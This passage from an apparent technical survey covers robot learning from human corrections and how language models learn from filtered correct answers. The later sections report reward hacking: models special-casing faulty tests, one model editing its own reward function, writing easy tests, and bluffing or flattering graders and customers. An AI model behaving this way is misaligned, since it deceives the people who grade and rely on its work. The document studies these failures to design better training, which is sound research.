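| Walker, only policies averaging below 400 | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Four-legged robot, only policies averaging below 400 | 101 | 393 | 746 |

Prioritised sampling means training the policy mostly on actions that the critic recently scored highly. In the last two rows, the clone did better than any policy that produced the recordings by combining good moments from poor episodes, which a filter on whole episodes can't do. However, these tasks give a reward at every step, which makes scoring actions much easier than it would be with a single pass-or-fail label at the end.

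### RECAP, step by step

The robotics company Physical Intelligence brought this approach to large robot models in November 2025 with RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe these steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert who can take over. Raters judge each episode on several measures of quality, which the developers combine into one success label.
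2. Each step costs 1, and a failed episode ends with a large extra penalty. The value of a moment in a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps left.
3. A network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction, using successes and failures alike.
4. The advantage compares the network's predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second of movement:
$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+49}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t).$$
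Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If the network predicts 500 more steps now and 430 a second later, the robot has gained 70 steps in the time of 50, so the advantage is +20. If the prediction rises to 560, the advantage is −110.
5. Actions above a threshold get a positive label. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the latest attempts pass. For a laundry task that the robot did reliably but slowly, they let only about 10% pass.
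6. The policy trains on all the data, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to the instruction. When the robot works alone, it gets the positive version.

In theory, the policy given the positive instruction acts exactly like a policy cloned from the positive actions alone, so the outcome filter's formula applies with a positive label in place of success. In practice, the negative examples still help the network learn. They also let the developers exaggerate the difference between the policy's behavior with and without the positive instruction, although too much exaggeration produces overly aggressive movements.

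RECAP's critic scores situations rather than actions, so it removes only the luck that comes after the one-second window. If a poor correction happens to free the package within that second, the predicted time drops and the correction gets a positive label. If every correction settled the outcome that quickly, the positive labels would mark the successes, and good corrections would again make up 69% of the positively labeled ones. A shorter window reduces the effect of luck but may miss the consequences of an action.

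Amin and colleagues don't score the human corrections but label them all positive, which they call reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well. But they also write that taking over is disruptive and that even experts "cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions". They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not have tried, and the robot's own scored attempts to refine the details. Labelling every correction positive corresponds to the first row of the table in the example above, so it does less to select good corrections than an outcome filter would.

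Other teams have copied this choice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does so, and gives the robot's own actions the same label only if they score in the top 30%. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) clones only corrections from successful episodes, but its version of RECAP labels all human-controlled stretches positive.

RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures roughly in half, compared with the same model before it trained on its own attempts. The espresso data included 414 unassisted episodes and 429 with corrections. For box assembly, each of two rounds added 600 unassisted episodes and 360 with corrections. Output on that task fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level after the second.

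The contribution of the corrections is harder to judge. In one test, successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 episodes with no corrections, which is good evidence for the critic. In another, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and did so 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it. No experiment compares RECAP with an outcome filter, or compares automatically labeling corrections as positive with scoring them.

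### Separating a clumsy takeover from a good recovery

*ROVE*, from June 2026, does not assume that corrections are good. Its humanoid robot has dexterous hands, and an operator in a motion-capture suit has to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the hands back before they make progress. ROVE calls this stretch *adaptation* and the part that follows *recovery*.

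As in RECAP, each step has a penalty of 1 and a failure has a large penalty, here 500. ROVE also applies the failure penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. If the operator needs 40 steps to adapt and another 200 to finish the task, the total is −740 from the moment of takeover but −200 from the start of recovery. The situations that led to the takeover therefore look almost as bad as a failure. The critic scores every 16-step stretch of the episode, whether the human or the robot was in control, and the top 30% get a positive label. A slow or mistaken recovery can get a negative one.

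This penalty also deals with the problem of success rates measured while an overseer is present. In RECAP, a rescued episode counts as a success that took longer, so a mistake that overseers reliably correct may not look very bad. To address the same problem with an automated overseer, Lin and colleagues regularly make the robot act alone for a stretch and measure its progress then, instead of inferring its skill from assisted successes.

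ROVE compares four ways of using the robot's attempts and takeovers on two tasks, erasing marks from a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster:

- HG-DAgger cloned every human action. It ended up below the starting policy on both tasks and often moved hesitantly.
- Filtered cloning kept only stretches with a high enough advantage, according to ROVE's own critic.
- An adapted RECAP used a critic that predicts average results, and labelled every recovery stretch positive.
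- ROVE scored the recovery stretches too, and had the best average success rate of the four.

The HG-DAgger result is a clear reason not to copy clumsy takeovers. The other comparisons are less informative about outcome filters, because filtered cloning here selected stretches by advantage. A filter that kept recoveries from successful episodes might have done better or worse.

Over three rounds of new attempts and takeovers, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard (from 9 to 16 successes in 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster (from 17 to 26 in 30). Improvements that large are probably real, but a gap of ten percentage points between methods would be only two or three trials. For each task, the critic also learned from 180 videos of people doing the job with their own hands, half of them failures, so a team without such videos may not get the same results.

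Comparisons between these methods and RECAP also depend on who reimplemented RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) adapted an open-source reproduction to its own robot because the original code was not available. It gave both methods equal amounts of recovery data and hid from the evaluators which method was which. But RECAP's data came mostly from ordinary attempts, while RePO-VLA's came from deliberately difficult situations. The paper concludes that neither result shows one method to be better overall.

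### Treating an interruption as a penalty

A takeover carries information even if the correction is poor, because people can often spot a mistake that they can't fix well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this information by giving the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. The robot then learns to avoid takeovers through reinforcement learning, with no other measure of success. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid that position, which is better than learning to brake hard.

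Their simulated overseers had two separate abilities, choosing actions and judging when the robot needed help. The table gives scores as a percentage of a reference expert's.

| Task | Overseer's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers when the robot does worse | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
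| Walking | 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |

The robot could far surpass a weak overseer who timed takeovers well, which cloning seldom allows, but most of the benefit disappeared when a weak overseer took over at random times. On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF reached 100% success at inserting a peg after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, and 95% at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

The method is equivalent to counting every rescued run as a failure, so a nervous operator can again make a careful move look worse than a fast one. It doesn't penalize failures that nobody interrupts, so a robot could also score well by failing in ways the overseer doesn't notice.

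### A bonus that must not flow backwards

Q-OIL, a method Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their study of when people take over, combines a task reward with a small bonus $b$ for each corrected action. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the human did without requiring it to copy the human closely.

This would backfire with a single critic. A critic usually scores an action by adding the immediate reward to its estimate of later rewards, so earlier actions get credit for what follows. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, each step of delay shrinks a reward by 3%, and a takeover lasts 20 steps. The bonuses are then worth about 1.5 at the start of the takeover, more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. The action that made the operator step in would get credit for most of that value, so the robot would learn to get stuck.

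Q-OIL therefore trains two critics towards different targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big],$$
$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,\mathbb 1[\text{correction}]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The robot chooses actions that score well under $Q_{\text{opt}}$. Because both critics use $Q_{\text{task}}$ to estimate future rewards, each corrected action gets the bonus once, and the bonus doesn't raise the scores of earlier actions. As the robot needs less help, corrected actions make up a smaller share of the data and the bonus matters less.

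In a simulated grid, a robot trained with a single critic got stuck, while one with two critics reached the goal. On three simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL's success rate stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL did best, HG-DAgger made some progress, and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time. This suggests that interruptions alone can be a slow way to teach, though it doesn't contradict RLIF's earlier results, since the tasks and time limits differed.

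Q-OIL also corrected the movements of a large pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while with ordinary reinforcement learning and some cloning it never did. It poured coffee beans successfully in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10. The first difference is much too large to be explained by luck in the test trials, but the second could be. Each result seems to come from one training run per method, and training runs can vary a lot.

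Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest overseers and shrank when the corrections were good. With simulated overseers that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* also adapts to variation in the quality of corrections, using the uncertainty of the human's corrections in each state to set how closely the robot has to follow them.

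### How optimism can reward luck

A critic that predicts average results may be too pessimistic when the recordings mix skilled and clumsy behaviour, because a better policy could do well from the same situation. ROVE deals with this by training its critic with an *expectile loss*:

$$L=\big|\tau-\mathbb 1[x<v]\big|\,(x-v)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the critic's estimate and $x$ is the result it should predict. With $\tau=0.5$, the best estimate is the average. ROVE uses $\tau=0.7$, so results better than $v$ pull it up with a weight of 0.7, while worse results pull it down with a weight of 0.3. If $x$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the two pulls balance at

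$$v=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is one half, the estimate is 0.7. Suppose in one situation operators choose equally often between a correction that always works and one that never does. In another, they have only one correction, which works half the time by chance. The critic gives both situations a value of 0.7. This is too low for the first, where a robot could learn to succeed every time, and too high for the second, where it can succeed at most half the time.

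This can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a careful approach always finishes in 60 steps, while a risky one takes either 20 or 120 with equal probability. The risky approach is slower on average, at 70 steps, but its expectile is

$$0.7\times(-20)+0.3\times(-120)=-50,$$

which beats the careful approach's −60. The critic now favours the gamble, as an overly high pass mark would.

For a single pass-or-fail event, a higher probability of success always gives a higher estimate, so the critic ranks the options correctly. Over several steps it may rank them wrongly, because its optimism compounds each time it builds on its own later estimates. A recovery that needs five lucky bounces in a row, each with a probability of one half, works 3% of the time. If the critic updates its estimate between bounces, it values this recovery at $0.7^5$, or 17%. It values a recovery that depends on a single 7%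 chance at only 15%, although that recovery works more than twice as often.

Implicit Q-learning, an older method that ROVE discusses, avoids this by using two estimates. The first averages over everything that can follow an action, and the second takes the expectile only over the actions in the recordings. The two situations above then get 0.7 and 0.5. ROVE doesn't do this because its videos of people contain no robot actions to score. ROVE's critic did about as well as implicit Q-learning in simulated mazes, but the physics there is essentially deterministic, so the test couldn't show whether the critic overvalues lucky outcomes.

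ROVE does report a sign that optimism can amplify errors. On the whiteboard, extending the critic's window from 16 steps to 50 lowered success from 80% to 65%. Also moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered it to 50%. ROVE attributes this to clumsy adaptation then counting as part of the recovery, so that the critic passes the recovery's high value back to it. The explanation is plausible, but the last drop is only three trials out of 20.

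### Hidden causes and noisy scores

A critic doesn't remove confounding, and can make its effects worse. In the earlier example, the overseer uses the forceful correction mostly on hard packages, so the gentle one succeeds more often in the data. A critic that learns these recorded success rates perfectly gives the gentle correction a positive advantage and the forceful one a negative advantage.

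| What the developer clones | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.25% |
| Corrections that succeeded | 70.3% |
| Corrections with a positive advantage | 65% |

Always using the forceful correction would give 77.5%. The outcome filter only makes the clone favour the wrong correction, but the critic makes the clone use it every time. Amin and colleagues assume that the robot's observations capture everything relevant, but acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true in general. Critics that also learn from the robot's unassisted attempts are less prone to this problem.

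Even without confounding, estimating advantage is harder than observing success. Grigsby and Qi found that most estimates were close to zero, where small random errors decide whether an action passes the filter. Typically, more than half the actions had a negative score, and in some cases 90% did, so each training step relied on few examples. Prioritised sampling helped partly because an action had to score well twice before the policy copied it.

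Suppose the good corrections have a true advantage of +0.25 and the poor ones −0.25, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. The critic then labels 84% of the good corrections and 16% of the poor ones positive, and a clone trained on the positively labeled corrections succeeds 82% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the clone does no better than one trained with the simple outcome filter. When two corrections work 92% and 88% of the time, a standard deviation of 0.25 leaves the critic barely better than chance at telling which is better.

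That calculation assumes independent errors, but a network tends to make the same mistake in similar situations. Grigsby and Qi tested this with a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The advantage filter still learned the task when 90% of the recorded actions were random, but it failed when 90% were deliberately bad, such as turning back just before the top. They suspect that so many similar examples made the critic overrate those actions. Prioritised sampling solved the problem in this case.

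Lu and colleagues argue that inaccurate value estimates are a reason to discard failures instead of training a large robot model with ordinary reinforcement learning. Discarding them is reasonable for a team with a few hundred recordings and reliable success labels. A critic becomes more attractive as failures accumulate, especially if the team can check the critic's scores against attempts the robot makes alone.

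## Language models trained on corrected answers that passed

Language model developers can run the same loop in text. A model answers a question, a person or another model criticises the answer, and one of them writes a revision. The developer keeps the revisions that pass a test and fine-tunes the model on them.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried this on short Python programs in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. A language model wrote the programs, and people explained in ordinary English what was wrong with those that failed their tests. A second model used each explanation to rewrite the program. The first model was then trained on the rewrites that passed, without the explanations, and solved about ten percentage points more problems at its first attempt. It gained less from training on programs that people had repaired themselves.

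A model may learn more easily from text that resembles its own. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that small models often improved more from model-written solutions than from correct human ones, even when every model-written solution ended in a wrong answer. Rewording the human solutions to sound more like the model also helped.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a cruder correction in *STaR*. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the new reasoning ended in the right answer, they removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as though the model had produced it without help.

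The hint makes the filter much weaker. Suppose that without a hint, sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. Passing then triples the odds that the reasoning was sound. If the hint raises those figures to 100% and 95%, passing hardly changes the odds. The hint also may not improve the reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compared models with and without the right answer on a test of step-by-step reasoning, and found no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

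In newer systems, the overseer is often a stronger model. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, had proprietary models research questions on the web. The researchers removed runs with broken tool results, bad formatting, wrong answers or low scores from a model judge, then trained a small model to imitate the remaining 33,000. For questions about images, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, mixed a few correct solutions from a stronger model into the learner's own attempts and gave extra weight to words to which the learner had assigned a low probability.

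This kind of help changes both how many successes the model learns from and which ones. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives an example with two right answers. Guidance raises the model's rate of giving the first answer from 1% to 10% and lowers its rate of giving the second from 4% to 2%. The overall success rate rises from 5% to 12%, but the first answer's share of the successes rises from 20% to 83%, even though the grader gives both answers the same score.

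Guidance is useful if it favours good answers that the model rarely finds. Kim and Barke trained a small model on mathematics problems that it seldom solved. Without guidance, training collapsed onto the few problems the model could already solve, and guidance delayed or prevented this. But in a simulation where the guidance favoured answers worth half marks, guided training got stuck on them, while unguided training went on to find answers worth full marks.

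### Where luck comes in

When a language model adds a given token to plain text, the result is always the same longer text, whereas a robot can't choose how a dropped package lands. An answer that passed once will therefore pass again if the model repeats it word for word and the grader is consistent.

But developers want the model to answer new questions. If it guesses B whenever it doesn't know the answer, it will sometimes be right. Training on those correct guesses teaches it to guess.

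*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives a simple way to estimate how many right answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky. It assumes that the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and a random pick is right with probability $c$, the lucky share of its right answers is

$$\frac{c\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-c)}.$$

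| Accuracy | Lucky share with four options | Lucky share with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 4% | 1% |

Real models can often rule out some options, so these figures are rough. Repeated sampling increases the share of lucky guesses. Suppose a developer collects ten answers to each four-option question from the model with 60% accuracy, and keeps one correct answer for each question that got any. When the model guesses at random, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. About 52% of the kept answers are then lucky guesses, compared with 22% from a single try.

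The grader's errors are another source of luck. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger. Suppose a good method of writing programs works 90% of the time and a poor one 40%, and the model starts out using them equally often. If the tests randomly reject 10% of correct programs and accept 20% of wrong ones, the filter still favors the good method, but it makes up 63% of the kept programs instead of the 69% it would with error-free tests. If the tests instead accept 90% of the poor method's wrong programs, perhaps because the method tailors them to the tests, the poor method passes more often than the good one.

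*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during training but failed stricter tests. About 48% were definitely wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The others included adequate programs that a faulty strict test had rejected, so a stricter grader isn't always more accurate.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had wrong or unphysical reference answers. When the reference answer is wrong, an outcome filter discards correct solutions and keeps any wrong ones that match it.

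Revising an answer in response to its score gives a model more chances to find gaps in the grader. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini reflect on its earlier attempts and try again, then trained it on the highest-scoring results. This may have made it more likely to game the task than the usual method of sampling and filtering would have. In very rare cases, the model edited its own reward function.

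Tools bring in ordinary bad luck as well, as in Sakib's simulated back office, where a quarter of the calls went wrong.

### How often right answers come from bad reasoning

Three recent studies checked the written reasoning behind right answers for different flaws. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, counted answers with at least one logically invalid step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts, such as guessing or numerical search, that bypass what the question was meant to test. Yeadon and colleagues recorded any false claim, even one made while exploring an idea.

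| Study | Models and questions | Share of right answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Three open models, mathematics | 20–40% |
| Ren and colleagues | Frontier models, hard science and mathematics | 8.2–44.1% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard physics | 16% (24 of 154) |

The last figure may sound worse than it is, because it includes false claims that the answer didn't depend on. Some of the shortcuts are also valid mathematics. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes that fit. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, this check proves the answer, even though the model avoided the intended method.

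Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts were more common on harder questions, rising from 2.2% on ordinary problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. They call their rates lower bounds because their automatic detector caught only 61% of the shortcuts experts had identified in a test set. But their figures imply that experts had judged about a third of the solutions the detector flagged clean. For a model that seldom takes shortcuts, these false alarms could make the measured rate too high.

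Older models did far worse on olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study by Mahdavi and colleagues in which at most about one in seven of the models' right answers came with a fully correct solution.

### What a model learns from these answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding right answers also improves reasoning. They analyse GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same question. Let $p$ be the share of answers with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for faulty reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average scores are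 then

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound reasoning and}\ \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for faulty reasoning.}$$

If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, training makes it more common. An outcome filter favours sound reasoning under the same condition, as expected, since filtered fine-tuning closely resembles a policy gradient. Wen and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training. They counted an answer only if it was correct and a judge model approved its reasoning. The trained model did better whether it had one attempt or 1,024.

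*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that training models only on whether their chess moves were right improved the moves but made the explanations much worse. The models explained their moves in a fixed format, so a chess engine could check each claim. The error in their estimates of who was winning rose by up to 112%, and their internal consistency fell by up to 69%. The same happened to step-by-step arithmetic in mathematics problems.

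Both results can be right, because a model can choose a method but can't choose whether its reasoning will be sound. Suppose that on hard questions a model attempts a proper derivation half the time and otherwise searches for a number that fits. The derivation succeeds 30% of the time and gives a wrong answer the rest of the time. The search finds the right answer 60% of the time but never justifies it.

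| | Before filtering | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use a derivation | 50% | 33% |
| Right answers | 45% | 50% |
| Right answers with a sound derivation | 15% | 10% |

Sound reasoning always gives the right answer here and faulty reasoning does so only 35% of the time, so Wen and colleagues' condition holds easily. But sound solutions still become rarer because the filter favours the search. The table assumes that the model learns which method to use but gets no better at either. If training also improves its derivations, as it may on easier questions, sound solutions can become more common instead.

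Ding and colleagues found that a model's accuracy rose steadily during reinforcement learning on mathematics, but about 30% of its right answers remained flawed. When they treated these flawed answers as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better on a hard mathematics test. They concluded that flawed answers help a weak model get started but hold back a stronger one.

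The final method gives sound right answers a score of 1, flawed right answers 0 and wrong answers −1, and compares each score with the average for that question. When wrong answers outnumber sound ones, the average is below zero, so training encourages flawed right answers. Once sound answers outnumber wrong ones, training discourages flawed right answers, without the developers having to decide when to switch.

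### A tendency that survived the filter

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed every bad outcome from the training data, but the model's *reward hacking* still increased. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Each programming problem came with some tests, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it.

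The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It did so 28% of the time.
2. The researchers kept only honest solutions. They took ten samples per problem to find them, used a model to detect special cases, and checked the results by hand.
3. They removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining solutions, including the reasoning before each program.

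On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased significantly more often than before training. When the instruction stayed in place during training, hacking fell, as expected from honest examples.

The programs did not game the tests, but the model's reasoning showed signs of the instruction. Half of the solutions mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In some, the model considered adding a special case but decided against it. Training without the instruction taught the model to mention the tests unprompted.

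An invented example shows how this can raise hacking. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's reasoning focuses on the tests 60% of the time with the instruction and 10% without it. Suppose also that test-focused reasoning leads to a special case 45% of the time, and other reasoning does so 2.5% of the time. The model then hacks 28% of the time with the instruction and 7% without it. After the researchers remove the hacks, 46% of the remaining solutions still contain test-focused reasoning. If the model learns to copy that mixture, but each kind of reasoning still leads to special cases as often as before, it hacks 22% of the time. That is less often than the instructed model that produced the data, but about three times as often as the model without the instruction.

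The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee for filtered cloning, which compares the clone with whatever produced the recordings. A perfect clone would have learned both the test-focused reasoning and that it always ends in an honest program. With 146 examples, the model seems to have learned the reasoning more readily than it learned to write an honest program afterward.

This explanation also fits the results for other models trained on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. Because the effect carried over to other models, it can't come only from *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait, mainly to similar models, through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

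The missing test is to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking no longer increased, the reasoning would clearly be responsible for the original increase. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable. They also say that their procedure is almost certainly not why frontier models hack, and they tested it only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them.

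The procedure is still close to ordinary learning from corrections. STaR and Chen and colleagues' method both generate text with help in the prompt, then train the model without that help in the prompt. A critique such as "this fails the third test" could leave the same kind of trace in the reasoning of a revision as the instruction did. Developers who train only on the finished program avoid some of this risk.

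Filtering works better without a change of prompt. *Steering RL Training* describes reinforcement learning experiments that either penalised hacks or excluded them from training, using a monitor that always recognised them. Both approaches curbed hacking, and the models performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Less accurate monitors also helped.

### Checking each step

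Process feedback rewards good steps as well as right answers. In the chess experiments, checking the claims in each explanation kept the moves just as accurate, cut the error in estimating who was winning by up to 30%, and almost completely restored consistency. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that combining step checks with a reward for the final answer made models rely less on shortcuts.

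Chess engines are unusually good at checking moves. In most subjects, people disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of physicists who independently marked the same solutions agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right but only 43% of the time on the first wrong step. Ding and colleagues found that many smaller models also struggled, flagging trivial faults such as a fraction left unsimplified, so they trained a checker by penalizing it more the further its answer was from the true error.

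Giving a checker the right answer can make it look better than it is. Yeadon and colleagues found that this greatly improved the detection of errors in solutions with wrong answers, but found no evidence that it helped with flawed solutions whose answers were right, which are the ones an outcome filter lets through.

A checker can also approve every step of a bad method, such as a search by guessing in which each guess is tested correctly. Ren and colleagues instead told a model not to use shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. Its accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the share of answers that were correct without shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction removed most of the shortcuts, but nearly half of the lost correct answers had been sound.

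### Approval in advance or judgement in hindsight

Step checks test whether each step is correct. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have an overseer judge whether each action seems wise before anyone knows its outcome. Training then uses only that approval and the action's immediate reward, so earlier actions get no credit for good results later.

MONA is meant to prevent hacks that take several steps. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards the agent when the program passes, it can learn to write tests that are too easy. Under MONA, the overseer judges the tests when the agent writes them, and the agent gains nothing at that step from making its later work easier. However, the agent can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering the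 overseer.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who rates an answer immediately has to predict how useful it will be, and that the answer itself can distort this prediction. For example, a shop's assistant can please a customer by falsely claiming that a television has the feature they want, and the customer discovers the truth only after buying it. RLHS therefore simulates the consequences of the answer and asks for the rating afterwards.

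Suppose the assistant hasn't checked whether the television has the feature. The customer immediately rates it 9 out of 10 if it says yes anyway and 6 if it admits that it doesn't know, so immediate ratings favour bluffing. Half of its bluffs turn out to be true, so in hindsight a bluff gets either 9 or 1. The average is 5, which is below the 6 for admitting ignorance, so averaged hindsight ratings favour honesty.

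Hindsight doesn't help if the developer then keeps only answers rated 8 or higher, because all of those are bluffs that happened to be true. Simulating several outcomes for each answer and averaging them avoids this, as long as the simulation is realistic.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different judges. The customer knows only what the assistant said, while an overseer who could see that the assistant never looked at the specifications would mark down the bluff without waiting for the result. Hindsight is little use when the agent controls the evidence, as with the easy tests, because the result still looks good afterwards. So approval in advance suits tasks where the judge can inspect the agent's work and the agent could tamper with the result. Hindsight is better suited to tasks where the judge depends on the agent for information but can later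 learn the truth.

User edits raise the same question. If a user corrects a draft and then sends it, a developer might count the corrected draft as a success. Sending it shows what the user liked at the time, which may differ from what they would have liked after reading the recipient's reply.

### Failed answers as negative examples

An outcome filter discards failed answers, which wastes most of the computation used on hard questions. Training the model to make failed answers less likely would put them to use, but it can make the model collapse because the objective has no upper limit. Cutting a failed answer's probability from 10% to 1% improves the objective as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%, so training keeps lowering the probability of answers that the model has already stopped giving. This problem doesn't arise when the model generates fresh answers at every step, because answers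 that it no longer gives drop out of the data.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* solves this by weighting each failed answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was recorded, capped at 1. A failed answer that the model has become ten times less likely to give has a tenth of its original influence. Successes keep their full weight. On school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model kept improving under this method, while plain REINFORCE made it much worse. With several rounds of training and careful data selection, 8-billion-parameter models trained this way matched a 70-billion-parameter one.

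Zhou and colleagues used failures differently. After training their web researcher on successful runs, they had it attempt each task several times and paired its two best runs with its two worst. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to train it to favour the better run in each pair, and its scores rose on all six tests, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The main comparison doesn't include a version given the same amount of extra training on good runs alone, so it doesn't show how much the bad runs contributed. Another weakness is that DPO can make the good run less likely, as long as it makes the bad one even less likely.

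Penalising a whole failed answer can also penalise good reasoning. *Shape of Thought* found that wrong answers often contain steps worth learning, which is one reason training on them helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a grader may reject an entirely correct solution only because the answer is in an unexpected format. Negative training then teaches the model to avoid that solution, while an outcome filter would only discard it.
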